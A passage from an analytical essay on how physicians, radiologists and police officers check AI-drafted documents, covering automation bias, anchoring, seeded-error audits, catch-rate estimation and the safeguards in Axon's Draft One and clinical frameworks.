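A hospital that counts every draft a physician sends unedited as correct can count wrong drafts as correct. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 replies, 50 of them wrong, and physicians send 40% of the wrong drafts and 80% of the sound ones without editing them. The hospital would then count 20 wrong drafts as correct. The 40% is the middle of the range in the simulation. The 80% is a guess, close to the 76% of drafts that the ophthalmologists did not edit.

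| | Wrong drafts | Sound drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent unedited | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Edited | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 unedited drafts, 20 are wrong, or about 2.6%. Knowing that a physician read a draft and changed nothing therefore cuts the chance of an error roughly in half. For other figures, let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, a the share of wrong drafts that pass unedited and b the share of sound drafts that do. The share of unedited drafts that are wrong is

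ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

Using Mass General Brigham's 7.1% instead of 5% gives 3.7%. When a equals b, as with a physician who signs every draft unread, the formula gives back e, so the absence of an edit is no evidence either way. The value of an unedited draft as evidence depends on the gap between a and b, which a hospital can't measure from its own records because they don't show which drafts were wrong.

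In this example, edited drafts are more likely to contain an error than unedited ones. If physicians miss two thirds of the errors, as they did in the simulation, about 33 of the 50 survive. Twenty of those are in unedited drafts, which leaves 13 in the 220 edited drafts, or about 6%. Physicians edit bad drafts more often than good ones, but they often change something other than the error. An edited draft is therefore a poor example of what the model should have written, at least until somebody has checked it again.

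### CT reports with errors inserted

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), a small pilot, gives a more reassuring result. A radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans, each starting half the reports from a draft and half from a standard template that describes a normal chest. GPT-4 prepared the drafts from the original reports. In half the cases the researchers had it add one to three seeded errors, which are known mistakes added to see what a corrector does with them. The errors were either findings that the scan didn't show or real findings that the draft left out.

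The median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds, or 24%. One of the three readers was slower with drafts on average, at 1,015 seconds against 947, although her or his median time fell slightly. An independent radiologist then looked for clinically significant errors in the finished reports, and found an average of 0.27 per report with drafts and 0.38 with the template. That works out at 8 errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29, and numbers this small are compatible with drafts being somewhat better or somewhat worse. (Four of the seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company.)

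Acosta and colleagues don't report how many of the seeded errors the readers corrected, so we can't compare their catch rate with the one in three for patient messages. The comparison is also a lenient test of the drafts, because the template can be wrong too. It states that there is no mass in the lungs, so when a patient has one, the reader has to notice and correct the text. Both groups were correcting text they had been given rather than writing a report from scratch. The pilot is some evidence that a draft with a few errors misleads readers no more than the template radiologists already use, but it doesn't show how much either one misleads them.

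### When the machine suggests an answer

Most experiments on automation bias give the expert a suggested answer instead of a text to edit. For example, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

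*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of this research, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Experience helped, but even the very experienced rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

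These gaps overstate the harm. Diagnostic Imaging points out that the study didn't compare the results with radiologists' performance without AI. The 80% is accuracy with a correct hint, which is probably higher than the radiologists would have managed alone, so part of the drop is the loss of that help.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, included the missing baseline, which is how often doctors make the same error as an AI without seeing its answer. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant proposed diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them only in a randomly chosen subset. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases where they saw its answer and 38.8% of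 cases where they couldn't.

The difference of 17 points could be chance. The 38.8% is more useful, because it means about two thirds of the apparent deference was doctors independently making the same mistake as the model. The cases were deliberately hard, and the share would presumably be lower for easy ones. Still, this overlap is a reason not to blame the draft for every flaw that Biro's physicians let through. The audit of emergency discharge notes supports this, since many handwritten notes left out the same items as the drafts.

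The closest parallel to an omission in a draft is a cancer that screening software fails to mark on a mammogram. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the UK's public breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, assessed them again with software that marks suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the software had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software.

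The readers kept looking around the images even when they missed cancers. The rate at which their eyes settled on a point fell only 6% on those cancers, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, but they may have looked in different places. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Overall they detected cancer more accurately, presumably because the marks were usually in the right places, but the same habit would make a reader miss a cancer outside the marks. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Taib's readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more, although a case with more marks also has more to assess.

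Some of the fall from 71% to 39% may have occurred because readers were less willing to call women back in the second round. That would also explain why they correctly cleared more of the normal cases in which the software had raised a false alarm, up from 21% to 39%. Everyone read with the software second, so the design can't separate the software's effect from that of seeing the same cases again.

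Wrong advice from a language model also harms experts' reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, their diagnostic reasoning scores were 14.0 percentage points lower than those of the physicians who received unaltered recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

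Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Physicians therefore don't seem to be unusually trusting of machines, and having a junior colleague write the draft would probably not remove the problem.

AI support did much more good than harm in a pathology trial where the AI was rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI support. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them. Twelve diagnoses met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, while 477 changed from wrong without AI to right with it. Still, those 12 are a tenth of the cases where the AI was wrong, so the pathologists did sometimes follow bad advice. The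 suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch's experiment and in half the cases given to the physicians in Pakistan, so those experiments can show how readily experts follow bad advice but not how often it causes harm.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to editing. Someone reading a mammogram has to give an answer on every case, but a physician editing a discharge summary isn't asked to judge each of its dozens of statements. Rejecting a suggestion also takes no further work, whereas rejecting a paragraph means writing another. Both differences should make editors miss more. But the physician has usually met the patient and knows things that aren't in the draft, as with the furosemide, and that should help her. The effect probably has the same direction in editing but a different size. The finding on unmarked cancers seems the most relevant to drafts, because a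 nodule omitted from a draft likewise gives the editor nothing to react to.

### How close edited text stays to the draft

There is also some direct evidence of anchoring in documents. In the research that Mass General Brigham describes, replies that physicians had edited were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to replies written from scratch. This isn't a fault in itself, because a good draft needs little editing and the physicians considered 58.3% of the drafts fit to send as they were.

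GPT-4's draft replies to patients gave more background than the physicians' own replies and were less directive. The most dangerous drafts usually failed to tell a patient to seek care immediately. A physician who would have written "come in today" may start from such a draft and send three paragraphs of accurate general advice that leave out that instruction.

People who label data for training models feel the same pull. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) asked 18 people to mark where events begin and end in ambiguous videos, and to label each event's type and whether it was normal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five with a model's suggestions already in place. The suggestions cut the average time by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds, and the labellers agreed with one another more, but the variety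 of labels they gave the events changed only slightly. Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly influenced where people marked the start and end of events. This seems plausible, since few people have strong views on the exact second an event begins.

When two physicians edit the same draft and end up with similar texts, they may agree because the draft was right or because they both started from it. A hospital that uses agreement between reviewers to check quality cannot tell which unless it gives one of them a different draft, or none.

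One large trial tested for anchoring and found no sign of it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,069 patients of 111 specialists at two hospitals in China. For about two thirds of the patients, a chatbot took a history beforehand and gave the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. If the specialists had adopted the report's content wholesale, their notes on these patients should have looked different from their notes on the others. But a classifier couldn't tell the two sets of notes apart better than chance, and the notes didn't differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

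The trial is weaker evidence against anchoring than its size suggests. The specialists spent an average of only 15 seconds on each of the chatbot's reports. Nobody inserted errors into the reports, and they contradicted the specialists' notes in fewer than 6% of cases, so even wholesale copying might have changed too little for the classifier to detect. The specialists also wrote their own notes after talking to the patient, which does seem informative, because reading a machine's opinion before an appointment may have much less influence than finding its text already in the note field.

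### Deciding before seeing the draft

If the draft pulls the expert's judgement towards it, she could form her own judgement before reading it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's opinion from the start. Others had to record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, and could then revise it.

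Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's opinion agreed with it less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. They rarely revised their answers, and they found the AI less useful. The extra step didn't take more time overall. But the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who decided first also passed up some correct advice, and the group that saw the AI's opinion first did marginally better. The order made very little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

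In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried both orders with 70 US physicians and a customised GPT-4. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored an average of 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians with conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. The model alone did at least as well as either group, so physicians could score well by agreeing with it, and the trial was a poor test of whether they could catch its mistakes.

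Everett and colleagues also noticed that the physician's answer could influence the model. They had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. Anyone using a model to check a physician's work should probably withhold the physician's conclusions until the model has given its own.

So deciding first weakens anchoring, and whether that helps depends on whether the expert or the model is right more often. With documents, an expert who forms a complete judgement before opening a draft has already done much of the work of writing it, so the draft saves less time or none. A quicker version would be to jot down the few things the summary must contain before looking at the draft. In the invented case, a physician who first wrote "new furosemide dose, chest scan follow-up" would have caught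 the nodule. This only works for things she remembers, and none of these trials tested it.

### Warnings, links and training

Another approach is to tell the expert where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians to work with or without warnings. All received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. The warning gave ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating for each case, which averaged the judgements of three models from different families.

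Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about six points. That is roughly half the loss that wrong advice caused in the earlier trial in Pakistan, although the trials used different models and the comparison is loose. The result is encouraging because the warning takes almost no time to read. The trial doesn't show which part of the warning worked.

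The traffic light rated a whole recommendation, but a draft would need something finer, such as highlighting on doubtful sentences. Highlighting could lead a physician to skim the other sentences, assuming they had been checked. The breast-screening readers similarly missed more of the cancers that the software hadn't marked. Highlighting also can't mark an omission unless the software adds a line saying what might be missing.

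Many products link each statement in a draft to its source so that the expert can check it quickly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how such links affect judgement. They had 46 physicians answer questions on skin disease on their own, then showed them a model's answer with its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

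When most of the physicians judged that at least one linked source supported the model's answer, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found no support. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer were less likely to keep it if a source seemed to support the model's answer. They kept it in 8 of 23 cases (35%), compared with 23 of 25 (92%) when they saw no support.

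Those numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supporting sources at random. Physicians already persuaded by the model's answer may have been quicker to see support for it. All the physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the model's, so deciding first didn't protect them much in these cases.

Linking each statement in the invented discharge summary to its source in the chart would expose the sentence about the physiotherapist, which has no source. The furosemide dose would link to an out-of-date chart entry, which would make the wrong dose look right. The summary doesn't mention the nodule, so there would be nothing to link. A list of chart entries that the draft doesn't use would help more with omissions, but after a week in hospital that list could be longer than the summary.

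Explanations have a similar weakness, because an explanation of a wrong answer can be as fluent as the answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw a visual explanation of each recommendation.

Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to adopt, but there is little evidence that it works. Every physician in the Pakistani trial of wrong advice had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered evaluating a model's output critically, and the errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so the course's effect is unknown. The experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions better than the novices, which suggests that knowing the subject protects people to some extent. A short course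 on AI can't supply that knowledge. Physicians might benefit more from practising on drafts with planted errors and then seeing which ones they had missed, since 15 of the 20 physicians in the message simulation finished it believing that the drafts were safe.

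## Keeping correctors attentive and measuring what they miss

A physician may check drafts carefully in her first week with a new tool and less carefully six months later. Correction fatigue is a drop in the share of errors a corrector catches, caused by the work of correcting, over one long session or months of repetition. Single-session experiments show that people miss errors, but not whether they miss more over time.

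Hospitals can count edits automatically, but a falling count is an ambiguous warning sign. A physician may make fewer edits because she is tired, because the drafts have improved, or because she has come to trust them. After seeing hundreds of sound drafts, she may have decided, perhaps without noticing, that most don't need a full reading. Rest might relieve her fatigue, but it wouldn't change how much she trusts the drafts.

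Suppose a corrector repairs 40 of the 50 errors in 100 drafts in January, a catch rate of 80%. In June she repairs only 24 errors in 100 drafts.

| Explanation | Errors in the June drafts | What she does in June | Repaired | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better drafts | 30 | Reads everything, catches 80% | 24 | 6 |
| Fatigue | 50 | Reads everything, catches 48% | 24 | 26 |
| Trust | 50 | Signs 40 drafts unread, catches 80% of the errors in the rest | 24 | 26 |

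If E is the number of errors and r is the catch rate, the edit log records only the product E × r, which is 24 in every row. Shorter sessions might help a tired physician but would do little for a trusting one, and if the drafts have improved, nothing needs fixing. Real logs are harder to interpret because they also include style edits, which a physician stops making, without harm to patients, after getting used to the model's phrasing.

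Developers who learn from edits face the same ambiguity. Abridge, which sells ambient documentation software, describes clinicians' edits as implicit feedback on its notes.

The timing of a drop in editing gives some clues to its cause. If a physician edits less as the afternoon goes on and recovers the next morning, fatigue is a more likely cause than trust, provided her afternoon patients aren't simpler. A drop on the day the vendor installs a new model suggests better drafts, though errors may also be harder to spot in a more fluent model's drafts. Physicians differ a great deal in how much they edit, so each should be compared with her own earlier record. These comparisons still give only guesses about r, and to measure it, the hospital has to know what was wrong with some of the drafts.

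### Long watches and rare errors

Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on sustained attention after the Royal Air Force asked why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter after that. Correcting a draft differs from this task because the corrector sets her own pace and has something to read.

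The rarity of errors may matter more than time. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect among experts in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

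The evidence for fatigue among experts is weaker. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed how 360 experts read mammograms from more than a million women. As the experts worked through a batch, the share of cancers they found did not fall significantly, and they raised fewer false alarms and got faster. So a hospital shouldn't assume that its physicians tire the way Mackworth's volunteers did.

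A corrector's catch rate can therefore fall without any fatigue, because the model has improved and errors have become rarer. Readers can still be better off, since fewer missed errors may reach them. If the laboratory figures applied to documents, a corrector would miss 35 errors in 1,000 drafts if half the drafts contained an error (7% of 500), but only three if 1% did (30% of 10).

Clinical notes fall between these two conditions. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians judged that 5.3% of the drafts they assessed contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, a physician with 20 visits a day would see about one such draft a day.

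Translators would make a better comparison than radiologists, because some of them correct machine output all day. Many complain that this is duller than translating. But a speed test like Plitt and Masselot's can't show whether they tire, because translators also get faster when they start to skim. Measuring fatigue would require counting the errors they leave in at each hour of the day, and there is little evidence of this kind.

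Direct evidence on clinicians is thin too. The Davis physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note and left 14.9% of notes unedited, but the pilot lasted only two months and its report does not show whether editing changed over time. A longer study could use the editing records behind *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (2026), which cover 1,295 clinicians at one European vendor's customers. Comparing each clinician's early and later notes would show whether edits decline, but not why.

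### An audit in five steps

To find out what correctors miss, a hospital can combine several checks:

1. Store each draft exactly as the model produced it, with the model's version and the information it worked from.
2. Plant known errors in a small share of drafts and record whether the corrector repairs them.
3. Give a random sample of the original drafts to a second person, who marks the errors without seeing what the first corrector changed.
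4. Have the experts write a few randomly chosen documents without a draft.
5. Follow what happens afterwards, such as addenda, calls from pharmacists and missed appointments.

Storing drafts takes little disk space. The bigger drawback is that a lawyer may later request a draft and see its mistakes. The stored draft shows what the corrector changed but not the errors she missed, so by itself it is only a more detailed edit log. The model's input needs storing too. A reviewer who opened the invented patient's chart a week later would find the new furosemide dose there and blame the model for missing it, even though the dose wasn't in the model's input.

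Planted (or seeded) errors measure the catch rate directly. Airport security has long used this method. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener straight afterwards. In a hospital, the safest version uses copies of closed cases, but then the corrector knows she is taking a test. With live drafts, the software has to hold the document when she signs, remove the planted error whether or not she noticed it, and show her what it was. It should also hide the draft from colleagues until the error is removed, since a nurse could act on a planted dose. The developer must exclude these drafts from training data.

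The main difficulty is that measuring the catch rate takes many drafts. If correctors repair 20 of 30 planted errors, their catch rate is 67%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, a hospital needs about 80 planted errors before the fall and 80 after. If one draft in 50 contains a planted error, that takes 4,000 drafts in each period, or 200 working days for a physician who writes 20 notes a day. A department can collect that many much sooner, since the Davis pilot produced enough notes for about 75 planted errors a month. Monthly figures would therefore be useful for tracking the group but would reveal almost nothing about any one physician.

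Planting more errors saves time, but people catch a larger share of errors when they are more common, so the test can understate how many they miss. In the mammogram experiment, people missed 12% of the cancers when cancers were common and 30% of the same cancers when they were rare. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's own. Some should be omissions, made by deleting a true statement such as the sentence about a nodule.

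A second reviewer can find mistakes that nobody thought to plant. If checking one draft against its recording takes 20 minutes, checking a sample of 100 takes 33 hours. Physicians can rate their own drafts much faster. At Davis, they took a median of 38 seconds per survey and reported 142 problems in 356 drafts, or 0.4 per draft. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation Framework* (July 2026) cites simulated visits in which ambient software made 3.0 errors per case with the potential for moderate or severe harm. The simulated visits may have been harder, and the Davis survey recorded types of error rather than counting each one. But the gap is large enough that self-ratings alone are too weak for a safety audit, so the hospital needs at least some checks by a person who has the recording and did not sign the note.

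### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

The second reviewer also misses errors. Capture-recapture, which biologists use to count fish in a lake, estimates how many errors neither reviewer found. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two people separately check the same batch of drafts. Reviewer A finds 12 errors, reviewer B finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors. A found 8 of B's 10, or 80%. If A found 80% of all the errors too, then A's 12 are 80% of the total N, so

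N = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

That leaves one error that both reviewers missed. The signing expert can be reviewer A, because her repairs are already in the log, and the 80% then estimates her catch rate. With counts this small, the estimate of 15 errors has a standard error of a little over one.

The formula assumes that an error B found is no easier for A to find than any other error. This assumption fails when the reviewers start from the same draft. Suppose the batch contains 25 errors. Fifteen are wrong statements on the page, and 10 are omissions that neither reviewer thinks of because the draft never raises the subject. The reviewers find 12 and 10 of the wrong statements, with 8 in common. These counts are the same as before, so the formula still gives a total of 15, which would mean the reviewers together missed one error when they actually missed 11.

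This bias can occur even when every error is possible to find. Suppose there are 20 errors, and the draft makes ten easy to find and ten hard. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each easy error and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds ten errors, and 8.2 of them are the same. The estimate is then 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12, instead of 20. Whenever the draft steers both reviewers towards the same errors, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks.

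Having B list the essential facts from the chart before opening the draft would weaken this effect but not remove it, because some facts are hard to find with or without a draft. The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap is too small if A knows things from the bedside that B can't see or if B flags things that aren't errors. A hospital that has settled disputed errors and given both reviewers the same information can reasonably treat the result as a minimum.

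### Documents without drafts, and what happens later

Comparing drafted documents with ones written from scratch shows what the draft itself changes. Writing one document in 50 from scratch gives up only about a fiftieth of the time that drafts save the hospital. Documents written from scratch can also contain errors, as the emergency discharge notes showed, so a reviewer still has to check both kinds against the chart.

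The documents written without a draft have to be picked at random, or physicians will choose the easy ones. A comparison of police reports shows why selection matters. Axon, which sells report-drafting software, compared 59 reports that officers wrote alone with 59 that began as drafts from its software. Axon picked the reports itself, from agencies in a voluntary programme, and kept only those between 150 and 1,200 words. If the software makes some reports very long, the length limit excludes those reports from the comparison.

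Outcomes are the only part of the audit that shows harm to real people. Hospitals already record many of them, so tracking them takes little work per document. But most errors never surface, and some surface years later. If nobody repeats the scan, the nodule missing from the report won't lead to a complaint, an addendum or a phone call.

### Police reports and Draft One

Axon's Draft One, a product for police, is a useful comparison because it includes several features meant to force officers to read the draft. It transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and turns the transcript into a first-person report, which the officer edits and signs. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, points out that a police report is often the only official account of an incident.

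Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the safeguards. Where the audio lacks a necessary fact, the draft contains a bracketed blank, and the officer can't submit the report while any blank remains. Before submitting, the officer types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail. By default, the software doesn't draft reports on felonies or arrests. Departments can also turn on two more checks.

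One of them inserts absurd sentences, such as a line about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Although these sentences resemble seeded errors, they don't measure what officers miss, because the block makes the removal rate 100% in every submitted report. An officer can also spot them by skimming, without comparing the report with the footage. A department would learn more by inserting a plausible error, such as attributing a remark to the wrong speaker, and recording whether it was still there when the officer first pressed submit. It would also need a reliable way to remove the error afterwards, and an answer for the defence lawyer who asks why the police planted falsehoods in a report.

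The other check requires the officer to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. At 20%, the officer must change 80 words of a 400-word draft even if the draft was accurate. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer can meet the target by reordering paragraphs. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee attention, and it makes the edits nearly useless for oversight because nobody can tell corrections from edits made only to meet the target.

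Some settings make careful checking harder. By default, officers in a newly created user role can read the transcript and generate drafts but can't watch the video, so they can't catch a misheard word by listening again. Officers can also copy up to half the draft into another system, in small pieces, before the software requires a signature. The digital rights group EFF found that Axon had told one Colorado department about a bug that, at least three times, let officers get around the safeguards.

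Officers who check drafts thoroughly may lose the time they hoped to save. Techdirt describes a trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, where officers using Draft One filed reports no faster because they spent so long deleting irrelevant material, fixing inaccuracies and adding facts. Most still thought the software was quicker, but the department dropped it in 2024.

### Who keeps the first draft

Until late 2025, Draft One did not keep its drafts for the departments that used it. In a recorded discussion that EFF quotes, an Axon product manager said the company did not store the original drafts "by design", to avoid "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Once an officer pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window, nobody could tell which words came from the model.

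Axon could still study edits at agencies that joined a voluntary programme. According to its *FAQ* (2025), a language model compared these agencies' drafts with their submitted reports, removed personal details and summarised the changes. Axon could therefore learn where its drafts failed, but a police chief without the drafts could not check whether officers were reading them. Axon's *Draft One* product card advertises usage reports that count drafts generated and reports submitted. A supervisor can use these to see who uses the tool most, but not who corrects its drafts.

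California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026 as the California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663*, now requires a police agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report (full text in AGORA's *California SB 524*). The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The law doesn't require a record of who changed which words, or any test of whether the officer read the draft.

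The president of a police officers' association told the California radio station KVPR (2025) that an earlier version of the law would have burdened short-staffed forces by making them keep "every AI-generated draft, interim, and final version". Measuring corrections doesn't usually require the interim versions, because the first draft and the signed report are enough to show what changed. They may not be enough when an officer rejects a draft and generates another, which Draft One encourages, because the final text may then draw little from the first draft that the law preserves.

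When the governor signed the bill, EFF noted that departments would have to stop using Draft One or save drafts themselves unless Axon changed the software. Axon scheduled a retention setting for December 2025, which is off by default, so California departments have to turn it on. The setting saves the original draft but no edited versions, and the software doesn't store what the officer dictated or typed for the draft. An auditor who finds a claim that isn't in the footage may therefore be unable to tell whether the officer supplied it or the model made it up.

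Police do have one advantage over hospitals. They normally keep the footage because it is evidence, so a second reviewer can go back to it.

### Proposals for monitoring clinical edits

The Davis team proposes that health systems track trends in the share of notes that physicians edit heavily and the share they don't edit at all, as early signs of changing vigilance. It also plans to test how well the vendor's edit figures match physicians' ratings of the notes, which is important because edit counts need to be calibrated against another measure.

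In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026), an analyst in medical billing, interprets the same pilot more pessimistically. Bala treats the 14.9% of notes that went out unedited as a sign that physicians had begun to put in less effort, and advises practices to track the figure. But physicians found no quality problem in 68% of the drafts they assessed. The two percentages come from different samples and the physicians were grading their own notes, so neither is a firm measure. Together they suggest that physicians edited many drafts with nothing seriously wrong. It is sensible to track unedited notes as a reason to look closer, but a target for them would fail the way Axon's minimum-change rule does, since a physician can meet it by changing a word.

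The CHAI framework doesn't measure how much clinicians edit drafts. It calls for hospitals to verify that clinicians review and sign every note, to keep checking this after launch, and to retain evidence for each visit, including the model's version. These records would help an investigator after an accident, but they can't show whether a clinician reviewed a note carefully or signed it quickly, because the note is flagged as reviewed either way.

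It also sets a target of zero "known" clinically significant errors at sign-off, and calls for a safety review whenever a finished note is found to contain an error that could cause moderate or severe harm. Because the target counts only known errors, a hospital can meet it most easily by not checking notes for errors. The number of errors found therefore means little unless the hospital also reports how many notes it checked and how thoroughly.

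The framework's privacy advice is that hospitals should minimise the storage of audio and transcripts, which conflicts with keeping recordings for audits. According to the framework, some vendors delete audio immediately and others keep it for up to about 90 days. After that, a reviewer has only the note and the chart. If hospitals drew the audit sample on the day of the visit and kept only those recordings until someone had reviewed them, they would protect most patients' privacy and still have enough to check.

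*VERIFY* (Nawab, 2026) focuses on the physician rather than the organisation. It proposes a six-item check for physicians to complete when signing, and ranks errors in four tiers by their potential for harm. A fixed list could remind physicians to look for omissions, which edit statistics cannot do, but they might also click through it at the end of a clinic without checking the draft. The proposal is based on published accounts of how ambient software fails, not on a trial of the checklist. A department could run that trial by randomly assigning physicians to use the list or not and planting about 80 errors in each group's drafts, enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points in the catch rate.

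## Choosing between the signing expert, a second reviewer and a model

If a hospital measures its correctors' catch rate and finds it too low, it can give some of the work to someone else. The candidates differ in their information about the case, their skill, their independence from the draft, their incentive to mark every fault, and their cost per correction.

| | Signing expert | Independent specialist | Worker from another profession | Model |
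|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the case | Has met the patient and knows facts missing from the record | Only the record | The record, and the recording if there is one | Only the text it receives |
| Skill | High, but varies with who is on duty | High, and the hospital can choose the person | Good at comparing a text with its source, weak on treatment | Good at narrow checks, weaker on open-ended judgement |
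| Independence from the draft | Low | Moderate, higher if he reads the chart first | Moderate, higher with a recording | Low if the same model wrote the draft |
| Incentive to mark every fault | Weak | Depends on instructions and pay | Fairly strong, since checking is the whole job | None of its own, so it depends on prompt and training |
| Cost per correction | Low, because she reads the draft anyway | High, and higher as drafts improve | Moderate, and higher as drafts improve | Tiny, plus the time people spend checking its edits |

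These entries are judgements. The transcriptionist and the physician are the only pair that a good study has measured one after the other on the same documents, which were dictated notes from 2016.

### The physician and the outside specialist

The signing expert's main advantage is knowing things that nobody wrote down. Suppose an outside specialist checks the invented discharge summary against the chart after the physician has signed it. The chart still lists the old furosemide dose, so he may well change the right dose back to the wrong one. But he will probably find the nodule, because he has time to open the scan report.

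The signing expert and the specialist differ less in skill, provided they work in the same field. But a hospital can choose its specialist, whereas the signing expert is whoever is treating the patient and may be inexperienced.

The draft will anchor the specialist too unless he reads the chart first, which the physician rarely has time to do. If he starts from the physician's edited version, he also inherits her choices.

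A second reviewer can also mark faults that the signing physician has no reason to bother with, but his thoroughness depends on how he is paid. If the developer pays him for each fault, he will mark many harmless phrases. It is probably better to pay him by the hour and occasionally test him on drafts with planted errors, counting both the errors he misses and the correct sentences he changes.

The price is the main objection. The physician's corrections are cheap because the hospital already pays her to read the draft, and in the ophthalmology experiment a change added only about 29 seconds to the time for checking. A specialist has to read the whole document for the sake of the correction. If he needs 20 minutes per draft and catches 80% of the errors, and drafts contain one error each on average, then each correction costs 20 / 0.8 = 25 minutes. If the developer improves the model until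 only one draft in five contains an error, each correction costs 125 minutes, although he is working just as well as before. (Twenty minutes is not extravagant, since nurse practitioners in one study took about 18 minutes to judge a single edit.)

### What transcriptionists and physicians removed from dictated notes

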